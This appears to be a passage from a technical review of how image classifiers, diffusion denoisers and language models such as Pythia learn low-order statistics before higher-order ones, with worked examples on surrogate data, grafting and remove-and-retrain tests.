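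Belrose and colleagues also use the series to suggest why networks might learn low orders first. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, moments get smaller as their order rises. For independent pixels, this decrease roughly offsets the growing number of moments, and the factorials in the denominators make the high-order terms tiny in an untrained network. Training can make those terms larger by aligning the derivatives with the moments. They offer this as an intuition, and real pixels are far from independent.

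Refinetti and colleagues are cautious about a related argument that expands the network in its parameters instead of its inputs, because that expansion breaks down early in training for networks that learn their own features. They also doubt that a network starts to respond to all third-order statistics at once. Their WGAN and diffusion images probably have somewhat different third-order statistics, yet networks trained on the two sets had similar accuracy on real photographs long after both had overtaken the network trained on the Gaussian clone. They suggest that only part of the third-order information affects learning at that stage.

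### An example with four bits

Suppose each example has four bits, each +1 or −1. The first three are random and independent, and the label is their product. The fourth agrees with the label 90% of the time.

As in the earlier example with three pixels, the first three bits have mean 0, variance 1 and no covariance with one another in either class. The fourth has mean 0.8 in class +1 and −0.8 in class −1. In both classes, its variance is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so its standard deviation is 0.6, and it has no covariance with the others. The fourth bit's mean is therefore the only mean or covariance that differs between the classes.

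One model, the "product model", multiplies the first three bits and scores 100% on real data. Another, the "fourth-bit model", uses only the sign of the fourth bit and scores 90%.

In a Gaussian clone, the first three values come from the same distribution in both classes, so their product gives no information about the label and the product model scores 50%. The fourth-bit model is right whenever a Gaussian value with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.6 is above zero, which happens 90.9% of the time. If we instead draw each bit independently from its own distribution within the class, the product model again scores 50% and the fourth-bit model scores 90%.

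We can trace this result in the Taylor series. Let y be the label and use the squared loss. The product model's loss is

(1 − yx₁x₂x₃)² = 1 − 2yx₁x₂x₃ + x₁²x₂²x₃².

On real data, the three terms average 1, −2 and 1, so the loss is zero. On the Gaussian clone they average 1, 0 and 1, so the loss is 2. The whole difference comes from the third-order term. The fourth-bit model's loss is (1 − yx₄)², which averages 0.2² + 0.36 = 0.4 on both datasets, but its accuracy rises from 90% on real data to 90.9% on the clone. Accuracy jumps at the decision boundary instead of changing smoothly, so the series doesn't apply to it.

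To graft the mean and covariance of class +1 onto class −1, we only have to add 1.6 to the fourth bit. Its values of −1 and +1 become 0.6 and 2.6, both positive. The fourth-bit model therefore assigns every edited example to class +1, and the product model assigns none of them to that class.

### Preserved and lost scores

Two more models show how a surrogate score can mislead. The "switching model" uses the product when the first three values are exactly +1 or −1, and otherwise uses the sign of the fourth value. The "brittle model" uses the fourth value when it is exactly +1 or −1, and otherwise guesses.

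| Model | Real data | Independent bits | Gaussian clone | Grafted examples assigned to target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Fourth-bit | 90% | 90% | 90.9% | 100% |
| Switching | 100% | 50% | 90.9% | 0% |
| Brittle | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |

On the Gaussian clone, the switching model scores the same as the fourth-bit model, but its decisions on real data never depend on the fourth bit. A high surrogate score therefore shows only that the kept statistics are enough for the model to score well on surrogate inputs. A real network is unlikely to contain an explicit switch, but one that used green water only when it found no fish would behave similarly. Grafting distinguishes the switching model from the fourth-bit model because the edited examples still contain the original three bits, which contradict the fourth.

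The brittle model relies entirely on a statistic that the Gaussian clone preserves, yet it scores no better than chance on the clone because the clone's values are off-distribution, meaning unlike those the model was trained on. A researcher who tested only the clone might wrongly conclude that the model needs higher-order statistics. Testing the independent bits would reveal the mistake, because they keep the original values of +1 and −1. It therefore helps to test several surrogates that keep the same statistics but differ in other ways. Belrose and colleagues made their range-limited images partly for this reason, since they expected networks to adapt quickly to the limits on pixel values.

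A score reliably below chance also shows that the kept statistics still influence the model's answers, but lead it away from the correct class. A model whose answers had no relation to the surrogates' labels would average 10% on ten equally common classes. Belrose and colleagues often found below-chance scores late in training.

### Redundant features

Deleting a feature may have no effect on the score if another feature carries the same information. Suppose we replace the fourth bit with three identical copies, and a model takes a majority vote among them. If we randomise one copy, the other two still form a majority, so the score stays at 90%. If we randomise two, the score falls to 70%, and if we randomise all three, it falls to 50%. Someone who tested the copies one at a time would wrongly conclude that the model uses none of them.

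*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces this problem to a common definition of a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. When several causes are each sufficient for an effect, which philosophers call overdetermination, the effect still happens if any one of them is removed, so tests that remove one at a time will miss them all. Mueller mainly discusses experiments that change the internal activity of networks, but the problem also applies to changes in their inputs.

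Photographs contain a lot of redundant information, so a network might recognise goldfish by colour, texture and outline, and keep most of its accuracy when it loses any one of them. Researchers can test for this by deleting features in combination as well as separately, or by making features disagree, as grafting does. The number of combinations grows quickly, though, and ten features already form 45 pairs and 120 triples.

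### Unfamiliar inputs and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how much unfamiliar inputs can lower a score. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way scored 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information needed for the task, but the original network could not use it.

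Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining as a general way to rule out unfamiliarity with the altered data as the cause of a low score. The researcher alters the training and test data in the same way, trains several new networks from scratch and measures their accuracy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the new networks differ from the original, but argue that if accuracy still falls, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original network too.

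They demonstrated the method on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the label. A linear model's accuracy fell quickly as they removed the other 12 without retraining, but when they retrained after each removal, it didn't fall until they began to remove the four. The original model's decisions did depend on the 12, because all 16 inputs shared a source of noise and the best linear model uses the 12 to cancel noise in the four. They were therefore wrong to take the drop without retraining as misleading, even though a new model could learn to predict the label without those 12 inputs.

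Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, make a similar point in general terms about tests that change a model's input and measure the drop in its confidence. For a single trained model, only the change in input can have lowered its confidence. Training on such inputs to make them familiar would produce a different model. The authors still think these tests can mislead, because a model's response to unfamiliar inputs may depend more on its random starting weights than on anything it learned from data. For example, if a model classifies the sentiment of single words and we replace each word with a placeholder it never saw in training, its answer may be largely due to chance.

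In the four-bit example, retraining on the Gaussian clone hides the original model's reliance on third-order statistics. The product model, which uses only those statistics, scores 50% on the clone, but a new model trained on the clone can learn to use the fourth value and score 90.9%. If we looked only at the new model's score, we might wrongly conclude that the product model didn't need third-order statistics.

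Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found related problems with using retraining to judge methods meant to identify the pixels a network relies on. A method scores better if removing the pixels it picks lowers the accuracy of retrained networks. On photographs of birds, removing half the pixels, scattered at random, left accuracy at 71%, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left it at 28%. Neither choice used any information about the original network. Blurring a method's map of important pixels improved its score in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring can't add information about the network. Retrained accuracy depends on what remains in the data, which may have little to do with what the original model used.

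A retrained network can also learn from traces left by the alteration itself. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, edited each class of CIFAR-10 so that all classes had the same mean and covariance. Two modern types of network at first learned more slowly than on the original images, but after about 16 passes through the data, their loss fell sharply and ended lower than on the originals. Each class's edit stretched the range of possible pixel values into a different shape, which the networks could apparently learn to recognise.

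Hase and colleagues suggest training text classifiers on altered inputs alongside ordinary ones from the start. The altered inputs are then familiar to the model, and the researcher can test the same model she intends to use. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points. The method can't help with a model that someone else has already trained. With surrogates, it might also change the result, because training on labelled Gaussian clones would reward a network for using means and covariances.

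Researchers can test both an existing model and a retrained version of it on surrogate data. If only the retrained version does well, the data contain usable information that the original doesn't use on those inputs.

| Outcome | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained on real data keeps its score on surrogates | The kept statistics are enough for its decisions on those inputs | Whether it uses them when other information is present |
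| Its score falls to chance | It can't classify these surrogates correctly | Whether the cause is missing information or unfamiliar inputs |
| Its score falls below chance | The kept statistics still affect its answers, but mislead it | Which statistics mislead it, and why |
| Grafting moves its decisions to the target class | The edit can outweigh the remaining evidence for the original class | Whether side effects of the edit contributed |
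| Deleting one feature has no effect | It doesn't need that feature while the others remain | Whether it uses the feature alongside a redundant one |
| It fails on surrogates, but a retrained model succeeds | The surrogates hold usable information about the label | Whether the original uses that information on real data |
| A model trained on surrogates does well on real data | The kept statistics are enough to teach much of the task | What a model trained on real data learns |

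## Which statistics do image networks use as training proceeds?

Image classifiers tend to use low-order statistics early in training and higher-order ones later. Refinetti and colleagues call this the distributional simplicity bias. Their main evidence is the experiment described earlier, in which a network trained on the Gaussian clone of CIFAR-10 matched an ordinary one on the real photographs for about 50 steps. The network was ResNet18, a widely used convolutional design.

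The match lasted longer with more realistic surrogates, about 1,000 steps for the WGAN images and about 2,000 for the diffusion images. Each step used 128 images, so 50 steps is about an eighth of a pass through the 50,000 training photographs, and 2,000 steps is about five passes. Training lasted 200 passes, so class means and covariances were enough to reproduce the network's accuracy only at the very beginning.

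The same order appeared in a two-layer network, two other convolutional networks and a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and has no convolutions. One possible cause was the random starting weights, because a neuron that adds up many inputs with random weights receives a roughly Gaussian total, which hides most higher-order structure. Refinetti and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a ResNet18 already trained to classify ImageNet, so its weights were far from random. It learned CIFAR-10 faster, but in the same order.

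They also tested whether a network moves on to a finer mixture of Gaussians before it uses higher-order statistics. They merged the ten classes into two groups and made two surrogates, one with a single Gaussian per group and one with a Gaussian for each original class. Small convolutional networks trained on either surrogate matched the ordinary network for the same number of steps. The finer mixture helped only later, which suggests that higher-order statistics caused the initial divergence from the ordinary network.

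### The order of learning in a single neuron

For a single neuron, Refinetti and colleagues could derive the order mathematically. The neuron computes a weighted sum λ = w·x of its inputs, up to a constant, and outputs σ(λ), where σ is a smooth function. The label y is +1 or −1, the classes are equally common, and the inputs average zero over both classes together. Under the squared loss, training moves the weights in the direction

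−E[(σ(λ) − y)σ′(λ)x].

We can expand σ as a power series in λ. Since λ is a sum of inputs, each extra power of λ multiplies x by another input and raises the order of the statistics by one.

1. The lowest term contains E[yx], which is half the difference between the class means. The weights therefore first grow in the direction m = μ₊ − μ₋.
2. The next term contains E[λx], which depends on the covariances. The weights now settle in the direction C⁻¹m, where C is the covariance within classes. This is Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method that gives less weight to noisy inputs.
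3. The λ² term adds no new statistical information, but the λ³ term brings in fourth-order statistics. If the classes are close to Gaussian, these add a correction proportional to −C⁻¹K(w, w, w), where K is the fourth cumulant within classes and w is Fisher's solution.

For example, suppose the class means differ by 1 in each of two uncorrelated inputs, which have variances of 4 and 1 within each class. The difference of means weights both inputs equally, while Fisher's discriminant gives the noisier input a quarter of the other's weight. If both classes are Gaussian, Fisher's weighting raises accuracy from 67% to 71%.

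Refinetti and colleagues checked the derivation on artificial data. Two of the inputs were drawn from one of two rectangles, depending on the class, and the rest were noise. The neuron's weights turned first towards the difference of means, then towards Fisher's discriminant, and finally towards a boundary that separated the rectangles perfectly. A neuron trained on the Gaussian clone stopped at Fisher's discriminant.

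The statistics that determined the position of the neuron's decision boundary changed, but the boundary was a straight line throughout, so the function the neuron computed never became more complex. The result depends on using the cumulant within each class. When Refinetti and colleagues used the ordinary fourth moment in the formula instead, the correction no longer pointed towards the best boundary.

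### Testing networks trained on real images

The derivation does not extend easily even to two-layer networks, so evidence about deep networks has to come from experiments. Belrose and colleagues trained networks only on real images and tested them on surrogates and grafted images at many points in training. They used MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, the SVHN photographs of house numbers, and CIFARNet, their own set of 200,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes. Most of the networks were ConvNeXt V2, a modern convolutional design, or Swin Transformer V2, in several sizes. They trained each for 65,536 steps.

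The first edit to the CIFAR-10 images used quantile normalisation to give images from one class the pixel-value distribution of another, the target class. All the networks tended to assign the edited images to the target class between about steps 16 and 4,096 (2^4 and 2^12). This tendency was strongest around step 512 and ended one-sixteenth of the way through training. When the edit also changed the covariances, ConvNeXt assigned over 40% of the images to the target class after 1,024 steps (2^10), compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

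The results on surrogates were similar. Accuracy on images with independent pixels peaked earlier and lower than accuracy on Gaussian clones. Accuracy on the second-order images with a limited pixel range peaked last. Network size made little difference.

Early in training, some networks were more accurate on independent pixels than on real images, probably because independent sampling makes differences in average brightness easier to detect. Suppose 100 pixels average 0.55 in one class and 0.45 in the other, each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.2, and a network classifies images by whether their average is above 0.5. If the pixels vary independently, the average has a standard deviation of 0.02, and the network is right about 99% of the time. If they all brighten and darken together, as they might under changing light, the standard deviation stays at 0.2, and the network is right about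 60% of the time. A surrogate can therefore make a low-order cue look more useful than it is in photographs.

Later in training, accuracy on the low-order surrogates and grafted images fell, often to below 10%. The fall was small on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, which Belrose and colleagues think is because means and covariances are enough to produce realistic images of digits and clothes. A surrogate CIFAR-10 "frog" has no visible frog in it, but a surrogate "3" still has the strokes of a 3, so a network that has learned to recognise strokes can still classify it.

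The house numbers were an exception in the other direction, because no network ever did better than chance on their first-order surrogates. Belrose and colleagues suggest that the colours, fonts and backgrounds vary too much for a digit's average image to reveal it. If half the 3s are white on blue and half are blue on white, their average contains no 3. Networks therefore use low-order statistics first only where those statistics help with the task.

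The curves for CIFARNet were much like those for CIFAR-10, but with lower peaks on second-order surrogates. This may mean networks move on to higher-order statistics sooner when images are larger.

### Image generators

Diffusion models also learn in this order. For about the first 1,000 training steps, Bardone and colleagues' denoiser did equally well on photographs and on Gaussian samples with the same mean and covariance. They also tested it on samples from a Gaussian that matched only the photographs' mean.

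At first, the loss was the same on all three sets. The loss on the cruder surrogate then stopped falling, while the other two kept falling together, so the denoiser had begun to use covariances. Bardone and colleagues found the same sequence, with noisier curves, on 100,000 greyscale photographs of celebrities.

### Why higher orders take longer

Classes of real images differ in statistics of many orders at once, so they can't be used to measure how hard it is to learn from one order alone. Székely, Bardone and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently*, using artificial data from the spiked cumulant model. One class is standard Gaussian noise in d dimensions. The other is the same except along one hidden direction, the "spike", where values gather around two points instead of following a bell curve. A final rescaling gives this direction the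 same variance as the others, so the classes have identical means and covariances and first differ at fourth order.

In the main experiment, the two clusters were centred at about ±0.95 along one direction, each with a standard deviation of about 0.30. They were easy to see once that direction was known, so the difficulty was finding it in d-dimensional space.

With unlimited computing time, a number of examples proportional to d is enough to tell the classes apart. Efficient algorithms, whose running time grows only as a power of d, appear to need about d² examples. The d² figure depends on an unproved conjecture that has agreed with the known answer in many similar problems. If the hidden direction instead has a larger variance, a second-order difference, an efficient algorithm needs only about d examples. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072 and d² is about 9.4 million.

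Székely and colleagues found that two-layer networks could learn the fourth-order task with about d² examples, in line with the estimate for efficient algorithms. Random-feature models, which keep a random first layer fixed and train only the output layer, did little better than guessing with the same amount of data. With d² examples they can learn only quadratic functions of the input, but this task requires a fourth-order one. Ordinary networks therefore do better because they adjust their first layer to find the hidden direction.

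Bardone and colleagues explain mathematically why this search is slow. Let α be the overlap between a neuron's weights and the hidden direction, where 1 means perfect alignment. With random starting weights, α is about 1/√d. If the lowest-order statistic that reveals the direction has order k, each training step initially increases α by an amount proportional to α^(k−1).

With d = 10,000, α starts at about 0.01. Training steps are then proportional to 0.01 for a signal in the covariance and to 0.01³, or one millionth, for a fourth-order signal. Bardone and colleagues prove that a one-neuron denoiser trained on each example once needs slightly more than d examples to learn the covariance and about d³ to learn an isolated fourth-order signal.

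### Why photographs are easier than the theory predicts

Real networks learn higher-order statistics much sooner than these estimates suggest. A greyscale CIFAR-10 photograph has 1,024 pixels, so d² is about 1 million and d³ about 1.1 billion. Yet the denoiser began to use higher-order statistics after about 1,000 steps of 100 images each, or 100,000 images. The estimates leave out constant factors, but Bardone and colleagues agree that the estimates don't account for such fast learning.

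One proposal is that low-order statistics help the network learn higher-order ones. In an extended version of the model, every example contains a random amount of a second-order pattern, comparable to a broad change in brightness across an image, and a random amount of a fourth-order pattern, comparable to a localised edge. If the two amounts are independent, learning the fourth-order pattern still takes about d³ examples. If they are positively correlated, learning the second-order pattern pulls the neuron towards the fourth-order one, and slightly more than d examples can be enough. The proof requires the neuron's starting weights to have overlaps of the same sign with both patterns, which happens by chance half the time.

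Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, found another way second-order statistics help. They trained a two-layer network to distinguish small patches of cotton and lace. In textures like these, the statistics are roughly the same at every position, so the Fourier amplitudes determine the covariances and the phases carry only higher-order information.

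They then swapped the phases between the two classes and tested the network on the resulting images. Early in training, the swap didn't affect accuracy, so the network was using only the amplitudes. Later in training, the network did worse on the swapped images.

They also trained new networks on altered textures. When they set all the amplitudes to one, only the phases could distinguish the classes, and learning began much later. When they instead gave the lace patches the amplitudes of cotton, the classes again differed only in phase, but learning was considerably faster. ResNet18 networks also learned faster with shared natural amplitudes than with flat ones, both on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet photographs grouped into ten broad classes.

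Natural images have much stronger amplitudes at low frequencies, so a few directions account for most of their variance. In simulations by Ricci and colleagues, a neuron quickly aligned with these directions, picked out the useful ones and then lost its alignment with the rest. A statistic can therefore speed up learning without carrying any information about the label, and a surrogate test of the finished network would not reveal its role.

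*Position* (2026), which argues for more research on training dynamics, suggests a different explanation for the order of learning. Networks may learn the most frequent patterns first, and frequent patterns in nature may happen to be easy to describe with low-order statistics. This could explain part of the order seen with photographs. But in the artificial data of Bardone and colleagues, both patterns occur throughout the dataset, and the network still learns the second-order one first unless the two are correlated.

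Order is also different from spatial frequency. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) measures simplicity bias as the share of a classifier's sensitivity that is to low frequencies, which are gradual changes across an image. A heavily blurred photograph of a frog contains only low frequencies, but the frog's outline still depends on relations among many pixels. A network could therefore score high on this measure and still rely on higher-order statistics.

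### Removing low-order differences from the training data

If networks depend on low-order statistics to begin learning, removing those statistics from the data should slow learning. Quirke and Belrose tested this by training new networks on images whose low-order statistics no longer differed between classes. Their simplest edit, LEACE, gives all classes the same mean while changing the images as little as possible. QLEACE also gives all classes the same covariance.

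To measure difficulty, they trained each network on larger and larger parts of the data and calculated the area under the curve of its loss on unseen images. A higher number means slower learning. These are their results for a version of CIFAR-10 in which they had standardised every pixel position:

| Network | Original images | Equal means | Equal means and covariances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 7.14 | 8.49 | 11.41 |
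| LeNet (small convolutional) | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.08 |

The increase for ConvNeXt with equal means is within the margin of error, but equalising the means consistently slowed learning and raised the final loss across the experiments. Making the networks wider didn't remove the effect.

Equalising the covariances made learning much harder for the two simpler networks but much easier for ConvNeXt. ConvNeXt benefited from the leakage described earlier, in which a network learns to recognise each class's edit, so its result doesn't show that covariances are unimportant. On CIFARNet, even two- and three-layer networks could learn to recognise the edits.

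Quirke and Belrose tried two ways to avoid the problem. The first applies the same transformation to every image, removing the directions in which the classes' covariances differ most. This can't reveal the label, but it leaves some second-order differences. In most cases it slowed learning less than equalising the means alone, and they suspect that it also makes the data easier to learn by evening out the variances. The second adjusts the images directly by gradient descent. It slowed learning in every type of network, but some second-order information may have remained. The evidence that networks need differences in means to learn quickly is therefore much stronger than the evidence about covariances.

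### Early and finished networks

Most of the direct evidence for reliance on low-order statistics concerns early checkpoints. By the end of training, the networks Belrose and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 no longer classified images by their grafted means and covariances. Grafting is better evidence here than a low score on a Gaussian clone, because a photograph edited by quantile normalisation still looks like a photograph. If a fully trained network classifies a dog as a dog even after the image is given the colours of a frog, the other evidence for a dog has outweighed the colours.

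The colours could still affect less clear cases. Average accuracy on grafted images doesn't show whether a finished network uses colour to decide between a blurry frog and a blurry bird. When Quirke and Belrose equalised the class means, the final loss was higher, which suggests that differences between the means remain useful throughout training, though this result comes from new networks trained on edited images. Low-order statistics alone are not enough for full accuracy. Székely and colleagues reported that removing the higher-order cumulants from each class of the CIFAR-10 training set lowered the accuracy of deep networks by up to 65 percentage points.

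These experiments also used small images and fairly small networks. Belrose and colleagues used images of at most 64 by 64 pixels, and their largest Swin network had about 49 million parameters. Refinetti and colleagues left the full ImageNet dataset for later work because it would have required a generative model for each of its 1,000 classes.

A fully trained network might still resemble an early checkpoint if it had little training data. Refinetti and colleagues trained their single neuron on fixed sets of different sizes. With few examples, the neuron had the same error on the real task whether it had learned from the real data or from the Gaussian clone. If deep networks behave the same way, a model trained to completion on a few hundred images may rely mainly on means and covariances, including any shortcuts they contain.

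## Which token statistics do language models learn, and in what order?

Language models also tend to learn low-order statistics first. In text, these are the frequencies of words and phrases. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Most models learn by predicting the next token. An n-gram is a run of n tokens, so "dog" is a unigram, "the dog" is a bigram and "the dog barked" is a trigram. A surrogate text can keep the original text's n-gram frequencies up to a chosen length and be otherwise random.

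### N-gram frequencies are moments

Belrose and colleagues proved that n-gram frequencies are the text equivalent of means and products of pixels in images. In the proof, they represent each token as a one-hot vector, which is all zeros except for a 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary. If the only tokens are "apple" and "pear", then "apple" is (1, 0), "pear" is (0, 1), and the text "apple apple pear" is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1).

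We can call these six numbers x₁ to x₆. The second, x₂, is 1 if the first token is "pear", so its average E[x₂] is the probability that a text begins with "pear". The fifth, x₅, is 1 if the third token is "apple". The product x₂x₅ is 1 only if both conditions hold, so

E[x₂x₅] = P(first token is "pear" and third token is "apple").

Squaring 0 or 1 leaves it unchanged, so the moments are exactly the probabilities that certain tokens occur at certain positions.

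The theorem also covers skip-grams, which are combinations of tokens with gaps, such as "the", any word, then "dog". It extends to embeddings, the lists of learned numbers that networks use in practice to represent tokens. Because an embedding is a linear function of the one-hot vector, two collections of text with the same n-gram statistics up to order k also have the same embedding moments up to order k.

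### Sampling from an n-gram model

To make bigram text, Belrose and colleagues draw each token from the distribution of tokens that follow the previous one in the training corpus. This gives a maximum-entropy sample. The entropy of a text is the sum of the entropies of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it:

H(x₁, …, x_N) = Σ H(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}).

Ignoring part of the past can't make a token more predictable, so each term is at most H(x_t | x_{t−1}), which the bigram frequencies determine. The bigram sampler reaches this limit because it uses only the previous token. Similarly, a k-gram sampler uses only the previous k − 1 tokens.

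The earlier example with three pixels has a counterpart in text. Suppose the first two tokens of every text are each "apple" or "pear" at random, and the third is "apple" if they match and "pear" if they differ. A bigram sampler produces all eight possible texts equally often, including "apple apple pear", which never occurs in the original. The entropy rises from 2 bits to 3 because the sampler doesn't preserve the rule for the third token.

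Belrose and colleagues left skip-grams out of their experiments because including them would have needed far more memory. Their bigram text directly preserves second-order statistics only for neighbouring tokens. The link between "either" and an "or" five words later is also second order, but the bigram text preserves it only to the extent that the link depends on the words in between.

### The Pythia experiment

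Belrose and colleagues tested Pythia, a set of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The research group EleutherAI trained the models on the Pile corpus and released checkpoints from throughout training. For each checkpoint, Belrose and colleagues measured the loss on unigram and bigram text in sequences of 2,049 tokens.

The loss fell steeply to a trough between steps 64 and 256, rose until step 1,024, and then fell again. The trough comes within the first 0.2% of Pythia's 143,000 training steps. The loss on unigram text reached its lowest point before the loss on bigram text did. The results varied very little between random seeds.

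These losses depend partly on how predictable the surrogate text is. The expected loss is the entropy of the source plus the divergence between the source's probabilities and the model's. This divergence is never negative, so the entropy is the lowest possible expected loss. Belrose and colleagues give the entropies as 2.89 bits per byte for the unigram source and 2.04 for the bigram source. A model that scored 3.0 on both would be 0.11 bits above the minimum on unigram text and 0.96 bits above it on bigram text. A higher loss on unigram text therefore doesn't show that a model has learned unigrams less well.

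On trigram text, the loss levelled off at about the point where the other two curves rose, and on 4-gram text it did not rise. These results are harder to interpret because Belrose and colleagues counted the longer n-grams in only part of the Pile. If a run of three tokens occurs only once in that sample, a 4-gram sampler must follow it with the same token that followed it there. Text generated from long n-grams can therefore contain copied pieces of real text, a form of leakage.

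### Why the loss falls a second time

The trough and the first rise resemble the results for image classifiers, but the second fall does not. A classifier receives one surrogate image at a time, while a language model near the end of a surrogate sequence has about 2,000 earlier tokens from the same source and can adapt its predictions to them (in-context learning).

Belrose and colleagues measured the loss of the largest Pythia model at each position in the sequence, at six points in training. Early in training, the loss was the same at every position. Later in training, it rose over the first few tokens and then slowly fell at later positions. Some of this decline appeared by step 1,000 on unigram text and more after step 8,000, while on bigram text it appeared after step 8,000. The initial rise makes sense because the first token of unigram text, and the first two of bigram text, look just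 like the start of a real document. The text starts to look abnormal a few tokens later.

This makes a late checkpoint's score a poor measure of what the model relies on. Suppose an early checkpoint has a loss of 3.3 at every position, while a late one has a loss of 4 near the start that falls to 3 further on, also averaging 3.3. The early checkpoint predicts all text from word frequencies. The late one starts by predicting ordinary sentences and adjusts when the text doesn't contain them, so its average loss on the synthetic text is little evidence of how it predicts a newspaper article.

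Scoring only the first few tokens would not solve the problem. In a 2024 experiment, *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* compared two models of 160 million parameters, one trained with full context and the other with only one token of context. Given a single token, the full-context model's predictions were further from the bigram frequencies than the other model's, because it had rarely been trained to predict from one token alone.

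For unigram text, a model may only need to fall back on word frequencies that it has already stored. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found that a single direction in a model's output weights encodes these frequencies. They write the model's prediction for a token w as

p(w | context) ∝ p_unigram(w)^λ L(w),

where L(w) is the support for w from the context and λ measures the influence of the stored frequencies. If one token is 100 times as common as another, the first factor favours it by 100 to 1 when λ = 1, by 10 to 1 when λ = 0.5, and not at all when λ = 0. On coherent Wikipedia passages, λ fell quickly as the context grew. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the tokens, λ stayed high throughout.

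For bigram text, the model can also look for earlier occurrences of the current token and check what followed them. Attention circuits called induction heads do this. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, derived a formula for what such a circuit can compute. When each token depends only on the previous one, and the sequence has no special starting marker, the predicted probability of token m is

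p(m) = [e^β N₁(m) + N₀(m)] / [e^β N₁ + N₀].

Here N₁(m) is the number of times m followed an earlier copy of the current token, N₀(m) is the number of times it followed any other token, and N₁ and N₀ are the totals over all m. Suppose "dog" followed "the" 4 times out of 10 and followed other tokens 2 times out of 190. With e^β = 100, the prediction for "dog" after "the" is 402/1,190, or 34%. Counting only exact matches would give 40%, and ignoring the current token would give 3%. Combining the two counts helps when exact matches are rare.

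Large language models adapt in a similar way to the transformers that D'Angelo and colleagues trained on artificial sequences. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024), three Llama-3.1 models continued random sequences of digits in which each digit depended on the one before. Their accuracy was between that of unigram and bigram counting, and it improved from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes near-optimal predictions even when the sequence depends on a hidden state. This ability is likely to distort a surrogate score more in larger models. Belrose and colleagues found that the smallest models' losses rose again late in training, perhaps because those models adapt less well or have less room to retain the n-gram statistics they learned early.

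Counting within the context can't fully explain Pythia's behavior, though, because even 10,000 distinct tokens form 100 million possible pairs, and a surrogate sequence contains only 2,048. The model probably also uses bigram frequencies learned in training once the context shows that longer patterns are unreliable.

### Limiting how many tokens interact

In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024), Rende, Gerace and colleagues built surrogates, which they call clones, that limit how many tokens interact, however far apart those tokens are. The clones come from models that predict a hidden token from the text on both sides of it.

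These models use factored attention, in which the output at position i is

y_i = Σ_j A_ij V x_j.

Here x_j is the one-hot vector of the token at position j, V is a matrix that relates tokens to one another, and A_ij is a weight that depends only on positions i and j, whereas the weights in ordinary attention also depend on the tokens. With one layer, each visible token adds its own score for the hidden token, regardless of the other visible tokens, so the model can represent only interactions between pairs of tokens.

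To represent larger groups, Rende and colleagues add layers and square the values that pass between them. Since (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b², squaring produces products of two visible tokens. The next layer can use these products to predict the hidden token, which makes a third-order interaction among the three tokens. Each further squaring doubles the number of visible tokens in a product, so n layers capture interactions up to order 2^(n−1) + 1. Two, four and six layers reach orders 3, 9 and 33.

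They tested the principle on artificial data with interactions among four tokens. A one-layer model did as well as the best second-order model, a two-layer model did as well as the best third-order model, and a three-layer model recovered the full structure. As the three-layer model's loss fell, it levelled off temporarily at the second-order and third-order levels.

The orders of the text clones are less certain. An appendix to the same paper gives the maximum as n + 1, which would make them 3, 5 and 7. The algebra supports the larger numbers, but the artificial test doesn't distinguish between the formulas because both allow three layers to capture four-token interactions. The models for real text also normalise the values in each layer, dividing them by a quantity that depends on many tokens at once, which could introduce interactions above the limit. A clone may also fail to match some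 statistics below its limit. It is therefore safer to treat the three clones as a ranking from simple to complex.

### Sampling the clones

Models that use text on both sides of a token are difficult to sample from, because their predictions for different positions may not fit any single distribution over whole texts. Rende and colleagues therefore used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm:

1. Start with a real passage from the test set.
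2. Hide one token and draw a replacement from the model's prediction.
3. Accept or reject the replacement by a rule that compares the model's scores for the old and new passages and corrects for how likely the model was to propose each change.
4. Repeat for the other tokens.

One sweep goes through every position in turn. They ran 20 sweeps on 620 passages of 128 tokens from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table shows what happened to one sentence. BERT here is a standard four-layer model with no limit on interactions.

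| Source | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | He was a restless cat, never staying in one place for too long. |
| Two layers | He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball to get wet. |
| Four layers | He saw a small cat, could not play in the park with flowers pretty. |
| BERT | Max was a small puppy who was buzzing in a basket for very long. |

The four-layer sentence has "He", "a" and "cat" in the same places as the original. These words are common in children's stories, so the model may have generated them independently. But they could also be left over from the original, which would be leakage, since real text contains interactions of every order.

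To check the clones, Rende and colleagues compared a model's loss on samples after 20 and 70 sweeps and found nearly the same curves. The loss had therefore settled, but a sampler stuck near its starting sentences could give the same result. They acknowledge that some correlation may remain. A more direct test would be to start the sampler from random tokens and check whether it produces text with the same loss.

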